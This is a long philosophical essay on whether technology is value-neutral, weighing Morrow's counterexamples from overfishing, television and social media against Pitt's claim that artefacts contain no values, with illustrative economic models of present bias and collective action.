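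This is good evidence that well-informed people with ordinary tastes use an invention more than they had planned to, but much weaker evidence that the invention has done harm on balance, which is what Morrow needs to show. Reducing people's use improved their concentration but had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and his co-authors estimate the loss from poor self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. On those figures, users lose part of the benefit of social media through short-sightedness but keep most of it.

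### Whether it is paternalist to call these choices bad

One might object that nobody is entitled to tell an adult that her evening in front of the television was a mistake. The objection is fair against a critic who just thinks playing the piano is nobler than watching soap operas. It also succeeds against anyone who condemns the neighbour, who is not failing by any standard of his own. In the phone study, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and the experiment gives no reason to think they should.

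The woman at the piano is different because the standard is her own. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest judging such cases from a "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now wish about her own future behaviour. But they admit the difficulty that her preferences last week conflict with her preferences tonight, and the critic has sided with last week's. The economist Robert Sugden presses this point in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), challenging the assumption that people who choose inconsistently have a rational inner self whose preferences are the real ones. For example, somebody who orders a pudding she had meant to refuse may just have changed her mind.

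We can avoid taking sides by asking the woman about more than one evening. Suppose she could choose one rule for tonight and the next six evenings. If she practises every time, the week is worth 2 + 6 × 2.5 = 17 to her, because each later evening of practice is worth half of 5. If she watches every time, it is worth 3 + 6 × 1.5 = 12. Even tonight, she would choose the rule of practising. She would make the same choice for the remaining evenings on each of the next four. On the sixth evening she would be indifferent, and only on the last would she prefer to watch.

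O'Donoghue and Rabin rely mainly on comparisons like this, where one outcome is better from nearly every point of view a person takes. The woman watches television because she faces the same temptation each evening and tonight's choice doesn't bind her tomorrow. Her situation resembles the fishing fleet's, with evenings in place of boats. Each evening she does better by giving in, though on almost every evening she would prefer that she never gave in on any of them.

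The objection also conflates a judgement with a policy. Someone can say that television left this woman worse off without saying that anybody should take it away from her. Participants in the phone study chose their own limits, and those who wanted none could ignore the feature. Allcott and colleagues usefully distinguish features that people would want more of if they were choosing in advance from features that they would choose to do without. Both kinds keep people on an app for longer, so a company or a regulator cannot tell them apart by measuring time spent on the app.

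### Whether people who misjudge themselves act in ignorance

Under Morrow's formulation of the neutrality thesis, a technology is not at fault if its users act in ignorance, and people are often wrong about their own future behaviour. Someone who buys a television sincerely believing she will watch only an hour a week is ignorant of something important. If all short-sighted choices involved this kind of error, the ignorance clause would cover them and Morrow would have no counterexample to the thesis.

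Economists call a person naive if she doesn't foresee her present bias and sophisticated if she does. In lecture slides, the economist David Laibson (2018) illustrates the difference with two smokers. The naive smoker promises to quit next week, though he has failed for years, while the sophisticated one says that he won't quit next week but wishes he would. Many people are in between, knowing that they will be tempted but not how strongly.

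In the piano example, the woman's choice doesn't depend on any prediction. She compares 2 with 3 tonight, and the figures are the same whether she expects to practise tomorrow or knows that she won't, so she would stay on the sofa even if someone corrected her beliefs. Danaher describes himself in much the same way in his IEET essay. He knows the trade-off between instant and delayed rewards well, but he has often lost days of useful work to social media and streaming.

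The phone experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants without access to the limits underestimated how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. In the model, poor self-control accounts for 48 minutes a day. These participants could check their screen time whenever they liked, but they still used the apps more than people who also had the limits, so information alone was evidently not enough.

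Foresight can even make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate, a sophisticated person may give in sooner than a naive one. For example, a man whose *β* is one half might own a bottle of wine that improves with age and would give him 4 if he drank it this week, 6 next week, 9 in the third week and 14 in the fourth. If he is naive, he waits for two weeks because he expects to hold out for the 14, which is worth 7 to him in advance. In the third week he compares 9 with 7 and drinks the wine. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would drink it in the third week, so in the second week he would compare 6 with half of 9 and drink it then. He knows that too, so in the first week he compares 4 with half of 6 and drinks it at once, getting 5 less than if he were naive.

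Ignorance does explain some cases. A naive person can put off a tedious one-time task, such as cancelling a subscription after a free trial, for months because he is always sure he will do it tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a slight present bias can cause him large losses, whereas a sophisticated person with the same bias loses little. Defenders of neutrality can reasonably say that the ignorance clause covers cases like this.

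Habits are harder to classify. Participants in the phone study were told three weeks in advance that they would be paid to use the apps less. They correctly predicted that cutting down would make it easier to use the apps less afterwards. People who acted on that knowledge would have started cutting down before the payments began, but the participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what Allcott and colleagues would have expected from such people. It is hard to describe this as ignorance, because the participants knew how cutting down would affect their later use and did not act on it.

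### When short-sightedness spreads

Morrow says that collective action problems often make short-sighted choices worse. As more people stay at home with their televisions, clubs and committees have less to offer the people who still turn up, which gives them more reason to stay at home. He sees a similar spiral in farming. When prices fall, as tomato prices did, farmers produce more maize or chicken to make up for the lost income, prices fall again, and people eat still more.

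Consider a village choir with 100 members. Each member loses 1 on the night by attending a rehearsal and gains 6 in later benefits if everybody comes, and these benefits are proportional to attendance. Fifteen members have a *β* of 0.5, forty have the average *β* of 0.75, and forty-five have no present bias. They all attend while the alternative is an idle evening worth 0. Television then raises the value of an evening at home to 3 for each of them.

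The fifteen most biased members now value a rehearsal at 2, so they stay at home. The forty average members would value a rehearsal with the full choir at 3.5 and keep coming, but with 85 singers the later benefits fall to 5.1. A rehearsal is then worth only about 2.8 to these forty, so they leave too. The remaining forty-five are fully patient, but the later benefits are now only 2.7, which makes a rehearsal worth 1.7, so they also stay at home. Everyone ends up with an evening worth 3 instead of the 5 they got from a full choir, and no member can improve matters by going back alone.

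The same thing may be happening on phones. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues note that their model leaves out how users influence one another. If one person's overuse makes an app more attractive to her friends and harder for them to avoid, they will use it more and form habits of their own. Poor self-control may then account for more than 31% of the time people spend on social media. Estimates of what a platform is worth to its users may also be too high, because researchers ask each person to value it while everyone else stays. The American students, for example, wanted payment to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone to quit together.

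Some American parents have tried to tackle both problems together by signing a pledge called Wait Until 8th. They promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most pupils are about 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families with children in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone.

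## Whether users or inventors are to blame

Morrow's counterexamples refute the neutrality thesis only if the people in them have no vicious preferences, and a defender of the thesis can argue that they do. The skippers who empty a fishery refuse to give up income for the common good, which looks like selfishness. People who watch television every evening instead of practising the piano are impatient. If selfishness and impatience are vices, the harm comes from vicious preferences, as the thesis requires.

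Morrow anticipates this objection. The impatience in question is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Someone who wants 100 dollars today because she can invest it has an ordinary financial reason, not a vice.

If a defender calls these preferences vicious because they leave people worse off, the first half of the thesis becomes true by definition. No invention could ever do harm through decent preferences, because any preference that led to harm would count as vicious. The defender therefore needs a reason to condemn the skippers other than the state of the fishery.

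### How much morality can ask

Morrow first replies that ordinary selfishness does not deserve condemnation, because morality can demand only so much of anyone. He cites philosophers who disagree about much else. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may agree with Peter Railton that people bring about the best results by devoting themselves to particular people or projects. Bernard Williams thought that integrity sometimes requires us to keep to our own projects even when doing something else would serve the greater good. Frances Kamm defends a prerogative to favour our own interests over other people's to some extent. On any of these views, a skipper may sometimes put his family's income before the fish stock.

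None of them defends unlimited selfishness. Morrow says that someone who would give up nothing for even the largest public benefit deserves condemnation. So it matters how much the skipper would give up by showing restraint and how much good that would do.

Morrow assumes that one person's restraint is nearly useless in a collective action problem, but this isn't true of the ten-boat fleet. If nine boats are fishing without limit, the tenth skipper can give up 1 by holding back, and the other nine will together earn 8 more. His best excuse for refusing is that the others are overfishing. If he held back, he would earn 1 while they earned almost 3 each, and it seems unfair to require him to subsidise them. So in a small fleet, his excuse depends on fairness rather than on restraint being useless.

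Impatience needs a different defence. Morrow concedes that pure time preference may be imprudent, but he doubts that this "psychological foible" is a moral failing. This is plausible when impatience mainly harms the impatient person, as when it keeps a woman from ever learning the piano.

### Users who know what they are doing

In his IEET essay, Danaher finds it harder than Morrow does to separate decent choices from condemnable ones, because so much depends on what people know. Danaher thinks a fisher who knows he is contributing to overfishing, and understands why everyone else is doing the same, deserves some blame for continuing. He likewise accepts some of the blame himself if he spends a whole afternoon streaming a series when he had something more important to do. He would tolerate occasional lapses.

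This rejoinder is awkward for Morrow because of the ignorance clause. The clause attributes harm to users' ignorance when they don't understand what they are doing, and Danaher finds them at fault when they do. Together, the two rules would leave Morrow with almost no blameless users.

But Danaher censures a choice, whereas Morrow's formulation is about preferences that a person can be condemned simply for having. People can choose badly while wanting only ordinary things. A father who speeds because he is late to collect his daughter deserves a reprimand, but his wish to be on time isn't vicious. A defender could extend the thesis to cover blameworthy choices as well as vicious preferences. Even then, "some censure" may be too little to account for the harm. If ten thousand people each deserve a mild rebuke and a fishery that fed a country is gone, it is odd to say that their faults explain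 the loss and the new equipment doesn't.

### Acts that make no noticeable difference

Philosophers have debated whether people do wrong when they contribute only slightly to a large harm. In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that someone who drives a car with very high fuel consumption on a Sunday afternoon, just for fun, violates no moral obligation. He reasons that climate change will happen whether or not she goes out, and that her drive would not cause it on its own. He compares her to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

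Sinnott-Armstrong admits that a person can sometimes cause a harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose three people are enough to push an occupied car off a cliff, and five are already pushing. He thinks a sixth who joins in helps to kill the passenger, because this person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. The Sunday driver neither intends harm nor does anything unusual. When critics say that her drive expresses a vice, he asks why it should be a vice to have fun in a way that harms no one.

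If he is right, people who contribute to a collective harm can be entirely decent, and Morrow has a counterexample. But the cliff case also helps Danaher, because knowledge seems to be enough for responsibility, even without intention. According to teaching notes on the essay, someone who pushed the car only for the exercise, knowing that a person was inside, would be just as responsible for the death.

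Sinnott-Armstrong does think that people have duties concerning the climate, chiefly to press their governments to act. If a bridge is unsafe, he says, I need not fill in one crack myself, but I should urge the government to repair the bridge. A worry raised in the same notes is that one letter to a politician is about as likely to change the climate as one Sunday drive, so an argument that excuses the drive may also excuse political apathy.

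In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend a slightly more careful claim, that morality does not require people to refrain from emitting *reasonable* amounts of greenhouse gas purely for enjoyment. A skipper has a better motive than the Sunday driver, since he is earning a living, but he is also responsible for a far larger share of the damage. The driver's excuse therefore does not automatically apply to him.

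Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the premise that such acts make no difference. One of his examples is a village that lives by fishing in a small lake. One extra fish seems not to matter, but if several dozen people each take one, the stock crashes. Kagan thinks that most of the extra fish make no difference, but that one of them takes the stock below the level at which it can recover, and no villager knows which one it will be.

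Suppose that forty villagers each take an extra fish worth 1 to them, that the crash costs the village 1,000, and that each has a one in forty chance of making the difference. The expected harm from each extra fish is then 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25, for a gain of 1. In general, if *n* people act, their acts bring total benefits *g*, and the resulting harm is *B*, the expected value of each act is

(*g* − *B*) / *n*

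This is negative whenever the harm outweighs the benefits. So a villager who cares about results should leave the fish alone, even though doing so will probably make no difference.

Kagan's calculation depends on each villager being unsure how close the total will come to the limit. If everybody knows that the stock can survive the loss of thirty extra fish but not thirty-one, and thirty-nine villagers are certain to take one each, the fortieth cannot prevent the crash. Kagan's other main example avoids this difficulty. A fish stock may collapse only once, but a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 sends for another crate after every 25 sales. Each customer therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so buying one chicken adds one chicken to the order on average, however many other people are shopping.

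Morrow describes fishers in the position of the fortieth villager. The others are already taking too much, so one boat's restraint would bring no lasting benefit. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls such cases closed, because the outcome is already settled. In an open case, the outcome still depends on what people do. She illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand intensely thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only one more drop, but Nefsky thinks there is good reason to pour it in, because an act can help bring about a result without making the difference by itself. If a machine were certain to fill the cart anyway, that reason would disappear.

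One might still blame a fisher in a closed case for taking part in what the group does. Nefsky replies with a story about two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in a five-dollar bill and another puts in a ten, which together buy three bars. A third passer-by has only a quarter. Adding it would make her a participant in the rescue, in the thin sense that the machine would hold 15.25 dollars, but the hikers would still get three bars. Nefsky sees no moral reason to add the quarter. If she is right, adding to a total has no moral importance when it cannot affect the outcome, and this applies to harmful totals too.

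*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, similarly argues that a lone co-operator has no point in holding back if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, and that the others are at fault. That is sensible advice for one decent person among wrongdoers, but in Morrow's fleet every skipper can excuse himself by blaming the other nine, each of whom can do the same.

Blaming the first few people to use the new gear does not avoid this circle when a fishery has a threshold. They harm nobody, because the stock can bear the extra fishing, and the last few users cannot make things worse. Only those near the threshold do any damage, and they may not know they are near it.

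Many people seem to condemn the first user anyway. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked participants which explanations they found convincing for why various acts were wrong. For acts such as taking more fish than is sustainable, 77% of responses accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, while only 20% accepted that the act had harmed someone. Participants also read about a lake where twenty holidaymakers fish and a more powerful hook comes on the market. Up to two people can use the hook safely, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for one man to use it, knowing that nobody else would. A later review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, concludes that both adults and children judge such cases by asking what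 would happen if everyone felt free to do the same.

This gives Danaher some support, but less than it appears to. Respondents were asked why the act was wrong, not whether it was, so the 77% doesn't measure how many people condemn overfishing. John's neighbours are holding back, so he would be taking advantage of their restraint, whereas Morrow's skippers have none to exploit. People can also judge that John should leave the hook alone without thinking him vicious for wanting more fish. Kagan similarly says that acts with negative expected value "should not be done", but he stops short of calling them wrong or forbidden, since most of them turn out to have good results.

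### Failings that everyone shares

Morrow's second reply is that even if limited selfishness and impatience are blameworthy, nearly everyone has them and no one knows how to get rid of them. A defender of neutrality who blames these traits for an invention's bad effects is saying only that technology would be neutral in a world of moral and rational saints. Morrow compares this to blaming the human body's susceptibility to a toxic insecticide rather than the chemical itself. That is partly true, but it ignores what we know about the people who will use the spray.

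The analogy is imperfect, because nobody can decide to be immune to a poison, while most of us can be a little less selfish if we try. Common failings can also still be blameworthy, as the history of slavery shows. But Morrow's argument relies only on the point that whoever releases a product releases it to people as they are, which is true even if those people are to blame for their failings.

The reply applies to cruelty as well as selfishness. If we should judge an invention against a background of common human failings, that background includes common cruelty. Morrow accepts this later in his article, observing that many people have vicious preferences of some kind, so it is sometimes possible in principle to predict that an invention will make the world worse. This departs from his own strict formulation, under which even the gas chambers count as neutral.

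Together, the two replies present the defender with a dilemma. If ordinary people can meet the standard of decency, decent people sometimes do harm with new inventions, and the thesis is false. If only saints can meet it, the thesis may be true, but it has little to do with any technology that real people will use.

An intermediate standard might avoid both problems. For example, we could condemn anyone who would gain 1 for himself by making other people lose more than 3. In the ten-boat fleet, the first six skippers to fish without limit would pass this test. The seventh would fail it, because he would gain 2 while the others lost 7. If the skippers all met this standard and stopped at six, the fleet would earn 44, more than the 40 it earned with its old gear. The new net would do harm on balance only if a seventh skipper also fished without limit, and he would have a preference we could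 condemn. In this fishery, at least, the thesis holds under a standard that real people could meet.

The same standard fails for the students Bursztyn and his colleagues asked about leaving social media. If we assume that every user adds equally to the pressure on the others, we can estimate from the average answers what one user's presence costs her classmates. When everyone is on TikTok, a student gains about 55 dollars over four weeks by staying and costs the others about 63 dollars in total. For Instagram, she gains about 47 dollars and costs them about 43. Neither choice comes near the 3-to-1 limit, yet on average the users would prefer that nobody had the app.

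On these figures, even a saint who gave everyone's interests equal weight would not leave Instagram on her own, because her loss would exceed her classmates' gain. A whole campus of saints could therefore be stuck with an app they would all be better off without. They probably would not have started using it themselves, since the first person to join would have gained about 37 dollars and cost the others about 53, but new students arrive to find the app already in use. The averages are rough, but they suggest that Morrow concedes too much when he allows that saints could avoid the bad effects of technology, since saints would also need some way to act together.

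### Whether to penalise inventors

Inventors are not necessarily to blame when users are blameless. Morrow thinks that the neutrality thesis is false, but that this doesn't settle what policy a society should have on research. A society might reject the thesis and still leave inventors mostly free, and he gives two reasons for leaving them free.

The effects of a technology are extremely hard to predict. A forecaster would have to know what people want now, how the invention will change their behaviour, what that behaviour will lead to, and how the invention will interact with others that don't exist yet. The Wright brothers could hardly have worked all this out for the aeroplane.

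Morrow's other reason is that penalties would discourage invention. No reasonable engineer would develop anything new if society might misuse it in ways she could not imagine and then punish her for it. Penalties could discourage her even if she could foresee every misuse. Suppose an invention brings 100 in benefits and 40 in harm, and its inventor earns 10. If she had to pay for all the harm, she would lose 30 and abandon the project, even though it would have left society as a whole 60 better off. Inventors usually receive only a small part of the benefits their inventions bring, so making them pay for all the harm would stop many inventions that are worth having.

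But an inventor who pays for none of the harm would earn the same 10 from an invention that brought 40 in benefits and 100 in harm. Morrow says his reasons are not necessarily decisive, and that opponents of social control will have to argue harder once they can no longer appeal to neutrality.

Both reasons count mainly against penalising inventors for bad outcomes, and much less against expecting them to look for harms they could discover. Heyndels argues that a designer's ignorance can be culpable, and that people who create new products for wide use have a "huge responsibility" to assess the possible harm. An engineer can avoid a penalty for failing to look for harms by looking for them, so that penalty should discourage her less than one for whatever strangers did later. Prediction also gets easier after a product is released. A company that revises an app every month and records how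 people use it knows far more than its founders did when they wrote the first version.

Inventors often say that if they didn't build something, somebody else would. They are in much the same position as the fisher whose neighbours are already overfishing. Nefsky discusses Williams's story of George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, a less scrupulous candidate will take the job, and the results will be at least as bad. Nefsky separates two issues that the story tends to run together. If the outcome is truly settled, George has no reason to refuse in order to prevent harm, but he may still have a reason not to associate himself with something terrible that he can't stop. Inventors are rarely as certain as George is. A rival may take five years longer or give up, and then the refusal does make a difference.

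### Conscience as a cost

Most people have some bad desires and usually resist them. Morrow extends his economic model to cover them with a conscience penalty, which is larger for more conscientious people.

Suppose writing her own essay is worth 5 to a student, and handing in a copied one is worth 8 because it saves her a weekend. Subtracting 4 for her guilty conscience leaves 4, so she writes the essay. Then somebody sets up a website that sells essays no teacher can trace. Because she is less likely to get caught, copying is now worth 10 before subtracting for her conscience and 6 after. Since 6 is more than 5, she cheats, though she is as conscientious as before.

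In the model, the website changes the behaviour only of students with a penalty between 3 and 5, who would write their own essays without it but copy with it. Students with a lower penalty were already copying, and those with a higher one still write their own essays. The students who switch are to blame for cheating, but the people who run the website have also contributed to it, in a way that they have not for students who would have cheated anyway. If they kept a register that teachers could search, and this reduced the value of copying from 10 to 8.5, a student with a penalty of 4 would go back to writing her own essays, because copying would be worth 4.5 to her and writing her own is worth 5.

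Morrow presents this as a sketch for future work, and it omits at least one important possibility, which is that the penalty may depend on what other people do. A student who learns that half her class buys essays may feel less guilty about buying one, so the website could eventually corrupt some people it did not tempt at first.

### Comparing designs

Morrow doubts that anyone can forecast an invention's total effect, but he thinks people can more often predict which of several designs will do the most good or the least harm. His example is an online service that gives information about political candidates' records and policies. The average voter places little value on studying candidates. If the service takes a lot of time or technical skill to use, she will ignore it, while well-funded interest groups will use it to choose whom to support. If it is easy to use, some ordinary voters will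 use it too.

For instance, suppose the information is worth 2 to a voter and 50 to an interest group, and finding it takes effort worth 5 on the difficult site and 1 on the easy one. The interest group would use either site, but the voter would use only the easy one, for a net gain of 1. The difficult site therefore gives organised interests an advantage over ordinary voters, even if its designers never intended this and every page is accurate.

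Comparing the two designs is easier than forecasting because many unknowns, such as who will stand for election in twenty years, affect both in roughly the same way. The designers need only a fair idea of what people want and how much trouble they will take to get it. They do not have to decide whether a voter who can't be bothered to read about candidates deserves blame.

Comparing designs requires a judgement about what is good. Morrow assumes that giving more power to the average voter rather than to vested interests leads to better or more just results, and someone who distrusts the average voter would rank the designs the other way round. A comparison also cannot show that either design is better than nothing. The owners of the essay website might find that a searchable register leads fewer students to cheat, but they would still have to decide whether to open the site at all.

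## Whether an artefact can itself hold values

Pitt could accept that Morrow's difficult website helps interest groups more than ordinary voters. Pitt's neutrality thesis is only that technological artefacts do not have, embed or contain values. A website might shift power from one group to another without containing a value, just as an icy pavement can injure people without containing one.

*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) retells a case from the philosophers Peterson and Spahn. A terrorist presses the button on a suitcase, intending to set off a small atomic bomb. If the bomb is there, ten million people die, and if the suitcase is empty, nobody is hurt. He acts immorally either way, but we judge the two events very differently. Technology can therefore affect our moral judgements even if bombs contain no values.

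Morrow's argument does conflict with what Pitt says about blame. Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality to evade responsibility for their own actions. In a passage that Miller quotes, he writes that machines don't make anyone do anything, so "You can't blame the machine". The overfished fishery counts against this claim if Pitt means that users are always at fault. But he could withdraw the claim and keep his argument about values.

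### Pitt's challenge to point to the value

Pitt (2014) presents that argument in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. As Miller reconstructs it, the argument has two premises. The first is that if an artefact held a value in any interesting sense, people could identify that value empirically from the artefact. The second is that people cannot do this. The conclusion is that artefacts hold no values, or hold them only in a trivial sense.

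Pitt's main target is Winner's story about Robert Moses and the low parkway bridges. He imagines a drawing of an overpass and asks his critics to point to the value in it. If they point to the arrow marking the clearance, they have pointed to a number, the distance between the road and the bridge. The drawing contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt wants a principled reason for calling the clearance a human value but not the others. In the finished bridge he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks of the values, "How much do they weigh?"

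Pitt also asks whose value an artefact would embody. Some people at his university, Virginia Tech, think its football stadium embodies a value. The president and the alumni see football as a source of prestige, others think the stadium stands for all that is good about the university, and the players associate it with their hopes of a professional career. Pitt replies that these are all people's values. An artefact's effects don't show whose value it would embody either, because they may go against its designer's wishes. If manufacturers had responded to Moses's bridges by selling lower, cheaper buses, Black passengers would have reached the beaches anyway.

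Pitt uses "a trivial sense" to mean that values influence every human decision. Miller gives the example of engineers considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. The more they value safety over saving money, the more certain they need to be that the method is safe, and the ceiling will reflect that judgement. Pitt accepts this but considers it trivial because it is true of any decision, not only those about technology.

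In their introduction to the collection, Kroes and Verbeek point out that traditional ethics assesses only agents and their acts. On that view, calling a gun neutral is as much a category mistake as calling it bad. This is a problem for the word "neutral" more than for Pitt's claim that guns contain no values, since he doesn't claim they are impartial.

Miller rejects the first premise because whether a value is present does not depend on whether anyone can detect it. A blind woman may admire excellence in archery but be unable to recognise an excellent archer. If Winner is right, Moses's bridges worked partly because hardly anyone noticed what they did, whereas an open ban on Black visitors would probably have met opposition.

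Heyndels finds neither example convincing. The blind woman might recognise a good archer from how he talks or how long he takes over a shot, since empirical evidence need not be visual. Some facts can also be identified only by experts. Most people could not tell from Twitter's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, but a programmer could. And a purpose that is hard to notice can still be noticed. Heyndels doesn't endorse the premise, which he thinks is vague about who has to be able to identify the value. He thinks it is better to answer Pitt by showing that people can identify values in artefacts.

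### A dike built for safety

Van de Poel and Kroes use the example of a sea dike to try to show that an artefact can itself embody a value. As Tollon explains, they set two conditions. People must have designed the artefact for the sake of that value, and its designed physical properties must be able to contribute to the value in the right circumstances. A dike meets both conditions, since engineers build it to keep people safe from floods and its height and mass hold back the sea. A natural sandbank may protect a village just as well, but it fails the first condition because nobody designed it. A dike that a dishonest contractor builds out of loose rubbish fails the second.

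The value also has to come from the artefact's own physical properties. A rare stamp is valuable, but according to Miller's summary it does not embody value, because rarity is not one of its physical properties. Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish between the value designers intend, the value an artefact embodies, and the value people realise by using it. If someone leaves the gates of a sound dike open during a storm, the dike still embodies safety but does not provide it.

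On this account, the dike's safety is a match between what the dike can do and what people built it to do, rather than another component like clay or stone, so Pitt's question about weight and colour seems misplaced. Pitt could reply that the dike has only the capacity to keep out water, while the wish to keep villagers alive belonged to its builders. Van de Poel and Kroes make the designers' purpose a condition of the value, so they cannot identify the value by pointing to the dike alone.

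### Features with no other justification

Miller proposes a test based on an artefact's physical features. If an artefact needs certain features to perform a value-laden function effectively, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features, Miller says the artefact embodies the value in question. This is only a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails the test may still embody a value.

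The test draws the principled distinction that Pitt asked for. A deep roadbed has an obvious justification unrelated to race, since it has to bear the weight of traffic. If the only reason for a low bridge was to keep out buses with Black passengers, its low clearance embodies racism, but the depth of the roadbed does not.

But it is often hard to show that a feature has no other justification. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but they also help elderly people stand up. The bridges are an even harder case. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and the sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence in 1999. Miller sets the dispute aside and accepts Winner's account for the sake of argument. But if the law already kept buses off the parkways, the bridges might have been built low just to save money. They would then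 fail Miller's test, even if Moses was as prejudiced as Winner says.

Heyndels uses the dispute against Pitt. Historians examine sources and compare rival explanations to find out what Moses wanted the bridges to do. People can therefore investigate an artefact's purpose empirically, even if they sometimes get it wrong.

### What an artefact lets people do

Accounts based on designers' purposes have trouble explaining how an artefact's value could change. Nobody can alter what the designers intended, so an artefact that stops serving its original value can lose that value but cannot acquire a new one. Tollon takes this objection from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who adds that two engineers could make physically identical devices for different purposes. Someone who examined the devices could not tell which value each embodied.

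Klenk argues instead that artefacts embody values by enabling, or "affording", valuable actions. The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordance" for an action that something in the environment makes possible for a particular creature. For example, a desk affords writing to an adult human, but it may afford shelter to an animal. Affordances exist whether or not anyone acts on them, so a glass of water affords drinking even if nobody is thirsty.

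Tollon adds that affordances differ in how much they matter to a person and in how strongly they invite an action. A forest path may be just a way out for one walker but the way home for another. A small handgun and an AK-47 both make it possible to kill, but Tollon thinks the AK-47 invites killing more strongly because its designers made it as lethal as they could. To show how design can make an action more likely, he cites workplace pensions in the UK, where participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37% when employers began to enrol workers automatically unless they opted out.

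This account comes closest to Morrow's, since an artefact that strongly invites an action resembles an invention that lowers the action's cost. But Morrow doesn't claim that the artefact embodies a value, and Klenk and Tollon have trouble justifying that claim. A knife enables someone to feed a starving man, but also to stab him. If enabling the first action makes the knife embody kindness, enabling the second seems to make it embody cruelty too.

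Tollon's idea of force might settle which value the knife embodies, but an artefact's force can vary from person to person. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada's experience of carrying a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero and knew that he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying the gun.

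### From functions to values

Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat a bridge as only a physical object. A physical description covers an object's position, mass and shape, and includes no values. But we also can't learn from such a description that a car has broken down. The laws of physics apply equally to broken and working cars, and we call a car broken only because it no longer does what it is for. To describe artefacts properly, we have to mention their functions, as engineers constantly do.

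Researchers also identify functions empirically. Biologists find out what hearts are for, and historians study what planners wanted their bridges to do. Sociologists may discover that a totem pole holds a tribe together although nobody intended it to. Heyndels argues from functions to values. If people made an artefact for a morally good or bad purpose, and have mostly used it for that purpose, he thinks this is enough evidence that it embodies the corresponding value. Sea dikes, gas chambers and benches with anti-homeless spikes all meet this condition.

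Heyndels can answer Klenk's objection about change because he counts later uses as well as the original purpose. An artefact designed for a bad purpose may come to embody a good value if people mostly put it to good use. But the more an artefact's value depends on its later users, the more that value looks like a summary of what those users do with it, and Pitt says the values lie in what users do.

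Pitt would therefore resist inferring an artefact's values from its functions. Evidence about purposes and uses shows what designers and users valued, and he never denied that people have values. Heyndels says that embodied values derive from what people intend or culpably fail to notice, and that people are the ones who should be held responsible. He and Pitt could agree on every fact about a dike and still disagree about whether its safety is a value of the dike. Heyndels shows that evidence can support or undermine claims about embodied values, so these claims are not empty, but he does not show that Pitt must attribute values to the dike.

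Heyndels cautiously extends his view to harmful effects that nobody intended. A 2009 video showed an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels suggests that such a camera goes against the value of fairness because it contributes to social inequality, whatever its makers intended. If he is right, Morrow's argument does threaten Pitt's formulation, because a net that leads decent fishers to ruin a fishery might also count as embodying something bad. On the more cautious accounts it would not, because the net's designers wanted to catch fish and that purpose justifies every feature of the net. Heyndels's extension makes it hard to say what embodying a bad value involves beyond having a bad effect.

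### Whether the dispute is only about words

Miller thinks the dispute matters in practice, partly because artefacts last. Attitudes to race in the United States have changed enormously since Moses built his parkways, but on Winner's account the bridges still keep buses out. The original builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Miller concludes that values in artefacts are not trivial, because they persist after people's values have changed.

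Pitt can explain why these effects last without saying that the artefacts contain values, because a low clearance or a staircase is a lasting physical obstacle. A boulder that fell across a path would keep out wheelchairs for just as long. When we say that the bridges embody racism, we add an explanation of why the obstacle is there. That explanation may be a good reason to investigate what else the planner built, but it does not make the obstacle more permanent.

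Miller also argues that neutrality would permit too much. Suppose most of the population had turned into flesh-eating zombies, and the survivors considered building gas chambers and furnaces to destroy them. Miller thinks that if technology is neutral, building them might be acceptable, but that if death camps are inherently evil, nobody should build them even then. He adds that if death camps were neutral, they would need good uses as well as bad ones.

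But Pitt's formulation doesn't imply this. Saying that a gas chamber contains no values doesn't mean that it has good uses, let alone that they balance the bad ones. Someone can agree with Pitt and still believe that people would only ever use a gas chamber for murder, which is reason enough not to build one. The zombie case shows a real difference only for people who think that building the chambers would be wrong even if it were the only way to save everyone left.

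### Morrow's 2023 chapter and its critics

The title of Morrow's chapter in Robson and Tsou's anthology, *The Values Built into Technologies*, sounds like a direct challenge to Pitt, whose chapter *Value-Free Technology?* appears in the same anthology. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi compare the two chapters and prefer Pitt's, mainly because they find it more coherent and precise.

They report that Morrow again argues from incentives, and concludes that a technology's results can be independent of its users' intentions. Besides collective action problems and short-sighted choices, he now includes accidents, because technology can make people's mistakes more frequent or more serious. He also discusses social media, where the designers want people to interact more and the users want contact with others. Nobody means any harm, yet users end up in echo chambers without realising it, and fear and anger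 spread.

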